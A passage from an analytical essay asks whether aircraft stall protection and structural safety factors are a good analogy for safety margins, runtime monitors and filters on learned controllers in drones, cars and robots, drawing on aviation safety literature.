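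Smith also cites an Oklahoma State University study that found US commercial stall accidents were about 66 percent more likely to be fatal in 2014 than in 1964. He concludes that the industry's protections have been ineffective. That goes too far, because the figures leave out every stall that a warning or a stick pusher prevented. Suppose 40 of 100 stall accidents are fatal. If a new warning prevents 45 of the nonfatal accidents and 5 of the fatal ones, 35 of the remaining 50 are fatal, so the fatal share rises from 40 to 70 percent even though fewer people die.

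Tests of individual devices support the premise better. With NASA's drooped wing, deliberate attempts to spin the aircraft rarely succeeded. The F-16's ground-collision system has saved at least a dozen pilots by its developers' counts, though it prevents crashes into the ground rather than stalls. But *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty* (McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, 2023) credits aviation's overall record to reliable parts, backup systems, protection against common causes of failure and, above all, lessons from experience. Copying stall protection alone would therefore not reproduce that record.

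### Does a learned controller have such a regime?

The machine itself certainly has a point past which it cannot recover. A car too close to a wall to stop is in as definite a danger as a stalled aircraft near the ground, no matter what steers it.

The comparison with aircraft is weaker for unfamiliar conditions, because an engineer who wants to keep a network within its training distribution first has to define where that distribution ends. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) note in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that the operating domain can be hard to describe completely for a network that interprets camera images. They add that a network can also fail unexpectedly on inputs within its training distribution, and that monitors for these failures are difficult even to specify.

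A wing does not stall below its critical angle, but a network can fail in familiar conditions and succeed in unfamiliar ones. The second premise therefore holds for the machine's physical limits but only loosely for the network.

### One angle and many dimensions

Many things change the speed at which a wing stalls. Smith's formula can be written as

stall speed = √(2W / (ρSC cos φ)),

where W is the aircraft's weight, ρ the density of the air, S the wing area, C the lift coefficient at the critical angle and φ the angle of bank. An aircraft that stalls at 50 knots in straight flight stalls at about 77 if it is a fifth heavier and in a level turn banked at 60 degrees. The critical angle is the same in both cases. A designer who measures the angle of attack therefore doesn't need separate margins for weight, bank and air density.

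Nobody has found a comparable number for neural networks. In *The Right Stuff for AI*, O'Connor recommends that developers borrow the flight tester's method of starting with the safest conditions and moving outwards in small steps. He warns, though, that an AI system's envelope may have more dimensions than an aircraft's. If testers divide each condition into 20 steps, two conditions such as speed and height give 400 combinations, but ten conditions give about 10 trillion.

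The best reply is that the vehicle around the network still obeys physics. A car 60 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second can stop on dry asphalt whether its policy went wrong because of glare, a rare sign or a software fault. The margin has to cover the harm, so the designer need not list every way the network could cause it. This works for collisions, falls and excessive force, but not for a household robot that stores bleach in a drinks bottle, because its movements are harmless in themselves.

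### Sudden changes

Engineers can usually predict how a small change in angle will affect a wing's lift, but a network can give the correct output for one image and the wrong output for another that looks almost identical.

However, stalls can also be sudden, and ice can lower the critical angle without the pilot seeing any change. Designers have still protected aircraft against such stalls, so a sudden change in a network's error is not enough on its own to make the comparison fail.

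Engineers can find a wing's stall boundary more easily than a network's failure boundaries. Clean wings of the same design stall at about the same angle each time, so engineers can test one aircraft and apply the results to the rest. Ice generally moves the boundary in a known direction, so regulators can require extra margin for it. A network may have thousands of places where its error jumps, and finding one does not reveal the others. A Lipschitz bound can limit how far the command jumps, but the command may still be wrong.

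Physical machines have also surprised their designers. McCormick and colleagues recall that engineers did not properly understand what volcanic ash does to aircraft until an airliner lost power in all its engines in 1982. Hail inside jet engines and ice in fuel at certain temperatures also surprised engineers. Knowing the laws of physics did not prevent these surprises, but it helped investigators explain them afterwards and design remedies that worked on other aircraft.

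### A certified wing and a retrained policy

A wing keeps roughly its certified shape for decades, but a company may retrain a policy every month. Vertical's *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* contrasts aircraft certification, which often takes years and millions of dollars, with car software that some manufacturers update every couple of weeks.

When a policy is updated often, its test evidence soon goes out of date. If each month's policy needs its own 3,000 failure-free trials to support a failure rate below one in 1,000, a company has to run 100 trials a day. Vertical argues that quick updates also improve safety, because software does not repeat a mistake once someone has fixed it. But a company still has to show that each fix works, since Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after an update meant to stop them.

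Designers can avoid much of this problem by leaving the protection unchanged when they retrain the policy. A mechanical speed limit needs no new tests if the vehicle's brakes, weight and surroundings stay the same. A learned filter may also keep working. *FAITH* (2026) froze a trained filter and then trained a policy through it. The combination scored 99.98 and 100 percent for safety in two simulated environments, about as well as a policy and filter that had learned together. Both simulations used the same machines and tasks the filter was trained for, so they do not show that a filter would still work if the task changed.

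### Decades of accident reports

McCormick and colleagues describe aviation's standard protections as little more than "cumulative scar tissue" from bad experiences. Engineers can apply old accident reports to a new airliner because its wings, engines and controls resemble those of earlier ones. Two learned policies for the same car, however, can have different weaknesses if their training data differ.

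Engineers have little experience with any new technology, but McCormick and colleagues consider AI a harder case than most. Boeing's 787 had unexpected battery fires soon after entering service, and engineers could investigate them because batteries follow physical laws. Safety analysis rests on the basic assumption that a system will behave predictably. McCormick and colleagues argue that learning violates this assumption and leaves engineers with no basis for meaningful predictions.

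That objection is strongest for a policy that keeps learning in service, but it is overstated for one with fixed weights, because engineers can repeat the same tests on it. Benchmarks now also give some basis for prediction. They show, for example, that many robot-arm policies cope better with new lighting than with a moved camera.

Developers can also gain experience where failures do little harm. McCormick and colleagues suggest flying a pilotless crop-spraying aircraft over a field that its operator keeps clear of people. Such a trial can reveal unknown faults, but it provides little evidence about flying over a city.

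Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, argue that traditional hazard analysis suits systems that are mostly deterministic and do not learn. They prefer System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe interactions between a controller and the thing it controls, because an accident can happen even when every part works as intended. McCormick and colleagues accept that such methods are useful but point out that a what-if question cannot reveal a danger the analysts cannot imagine. An analyst who has never thought about flooded roads may miss them with either method.

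### Does protection invite riskier use?

People who feel protected may take more risks, which offsets part of the protection's benefit. Psychologists and economists call this risk compensation and have long debated whether seat belts and anti-lock brakes cause it in drivers.

The vehicle that can detect obstacles 30 metres ahead could easily show this effect. Suppose its owner replaces brakes that slow it at 6 m/s² with ones that slow it at 8 m/s². At the old top speed of 16.2 m/s, the vehicle would now stop with 5.5 metres to spare. If the driver speeds up to 18.3 m/s instead, the spare distance disappears, and the vehicle has 27 percent more kinetic energy if it hits something.

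The Cirrus record offers weak evidence both for and against the idea that a parachute leads pilots to take more risks. The high early accident rate is consistent with owners flying in conditions they would otherwise have avoided, but the rate fell after the training changed, although the equipment stayed the same. Neither observation is conclusive, because accident rates do not show how the same pilots would have flown without a parachute. Even pilots who take no extra risks can get out of practice at flying without protection, as the crew of Air France 447 had.

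Organisations can use up a margin too. Fenn and colleagues examine a proposal by Groß and colleagues (2022) for road vehicles. Software estimates a quantity such as tyre grip and substitutes a worst-case value when the estimate is too uncertain. One version tolerates more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky, so that the vehicle doesn't always have to drive for the worst case. Fenn and colleagues object that this conflicts with an aviation principle that margins should allow for conditions nobody has foreseen. They also warn of practical drift, in which many small reductions in margin take an operation into a more dangerous region than its regulator approved, while everyone still believes it is safe.

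Training can make a learned policy depend on its protection, even though the policy has no feeling of safety. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) concludes that training with runtime assurance always carries this risk. *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed the protection from several simulated machines, along with a penalty that discourages risky commands. One measure of deviation roughly doubled for a pole balanced on a cart, from 2.95 to 5.81, and tripled for a four-rotor drone, from 2.33 to 6.99. These results show that the protection was useful, but they are weaker evidence of dependence because the penalty was removed too.

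*FAITH* found the opposite tendency. Its policy performed worse and tended to issue more unsafe commands when it was no longer trained through the filter. A policy trained through a filter can therefore learn either to rely on it or to avoid triggering it.

Protection may also persuade people to use a controller they would not otherwise trust. SAIF Autonomy's *Safe Experimentation With LLM Controlled UAVs* (2025) describes a drone flown by a large language model, a network trained mainly on text. The drone got through a narrow air corridor because runtime assurance made many small corrections to its path. The protection worked, but the need for so many corrections reflects poorly on the language model's flying. SAIF Autonomy, which was reporting on its own work, sensibly also requires the model to account for no-fly zones and height limits when it plans.

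### Safety factors and guardrails

Engineers borrow ideas besides stall protection for learned controllers, including the structural safety factor. US rules require the structure of a large aircraft to withstand 1.5 times its limit load, normally the greatest load that designers expect in service. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, trace the figure to the 1930s and find no single origin for it. It evolved with experience, including the observation that aircraft with about that much extra strength were flying safely.

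The safety factor is meant to cover a few problems, mainly occasional loads above the limit and parts that are slightly thin but within tolerance. Zipay and colleagues stress that it does not cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, weak material or faulty manufacture. It also cannot cover every load. For example, a Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in 1966 in turbulence far beyond its design limit.

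For the vehicle that sees 30 metres ahead, a factor of 1.5 would mean planning to stop within 20 metres. With braking of 6 m/s², its highest speed falls from 16.2 to 12.8 m/s. It can then still stop within 30 metres if the real braking is only about 3.5 m/s², but on the surface that allows only 2 m/s², it needs 47 metres. The factor usefully protects against moderate errors, but a designer cannot learn from it how slippery an unfamiliar road can be.

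Larsen and Raju's *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach* describes a method that treats loads and strengths as ranges of values with probabilities and predicts failures where the two ranges overlap. The method makes better use of data than a fixed safety factor, but the designer must know how often the extreme loads occur, and does not know this for conditions missing from the data.

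Fenn and colleagues discuss something close to a safety factor for a network's output. A network that detects objects draws a box around each one, and the box may miss part of the object. Schuster and colleagues (2022) enlarge every box by a factor calculated from the errors seen in training, and prove that the larger box contains the whole object for errors up to that size. This works only for objects the network has found, because a pedestrian it fails to detect has no box to enlarge.

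A guardrail, by contrast, assumes that its builders know where the edge is. Road engineers can see the edge of a cliff and put a barrier in front of it to protect drivers who have not noticed the drop. They need to know roughly how heavy and how fast a car might be, but not why it might leave the road. The virtual boundary in the F-16 tests was this kind of guardrail because the engineers had chosen its position themselves. A learned safety filter has to estimate where the edge is, so calling it a guardrail can make it sound more reliable than it is.

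### Who accepts the analogy

Published opinions on the comparison do not divide neatly by profession. Fenn and colleagues, who work in aerospace companies and at the University of York, conclude that aviation's established designs remain valid in principle but need changes to handle the ways learned components fail. They call the evidence for runtime assurance in aviation compelling.

Aviation grades functions from level A, the most critical, to level E. Engineers can usually build a simple monitor and fallback to level A and then allow the complex function being monitored to meet only level C, provided the monitor detects every failure of that function under all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues' main doubt is whether a monitor can do this for a learned function, particularly since many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned. The monitor may then be as hard to verify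 as the policy.

Safety engineers also disagree about which inputs the monitor should use. Fenn and colleagues describe a monitor with its own sensors, which could, for example, detect low visibility and reject the output of a network trained in clear air. They report an objection by Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), who argue that the monitor should use the same inputs as the main system, because the main system will surely perceive its surroundings better. Sharing inputs gives the monitor better information, but glare can then cause errors in both the monitor and the policy.

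McCormick and colleagues recommend slow, incremental use. O'Connor is more hopeful and thinks it is still unknown whether AI is inherently harder to analyse than aircraft or merely lacks the instruments and decades of testing that aviation has had.

Control theorists rely less on the analogy. Singletary and colleagues, for instance, define the safe set mathematically and prove that their filter keeps a modelled aircraft inside it. The proof depends on a good enough model of the machine, not on any resemblance between a policy and a wing.

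Some machine-learning researchers come close to treating the edge of the training data as a stall boundary. Castañeda and colleagues steer the machine back towards familiar situations, and Seo and colleagues count unpredictable outcomes as failures. Others try to move the boundary outwards by training on more varied conditions. Aircraft designers have done both, by limiting the angle a wing can reach and by raising the angle at which it stalls. But they could measure both angles, so they could calculate how much margin each change added.

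### Tasks that suit the analogy

| Task | Does the analogy help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a winged drone above its stalling speed | Yes, almost literally | The wing obeys the same laws whether a person or a network flies it |
| Stopping a warehouse robot before it hits someone | Yes | Distance, speed and braking give a margin, and the operator can control the floor |
| Driving on public roads in winter | Partly | The stopping margin is clear, but no useful lower bound on grip is known |
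| Obeying signs at a closed freeway lane | Very little | The car can have good grip and a clear path and still be somewhere it must not go |
| Tidying a kitchen | Only for the robot's movements | Putting an object in the wrong place can be harmful without force or speed |

The comparison with aircraft can hold for only some of a machine's tasks. A car's designer can use physics to set a stopping margin, as an aircraft designer would, but needs other evidence that the car will respond correctly to a police officer's hand signals. The comparison is most misleading when good results on stopping make people more confident about how the car will handle hand signals.
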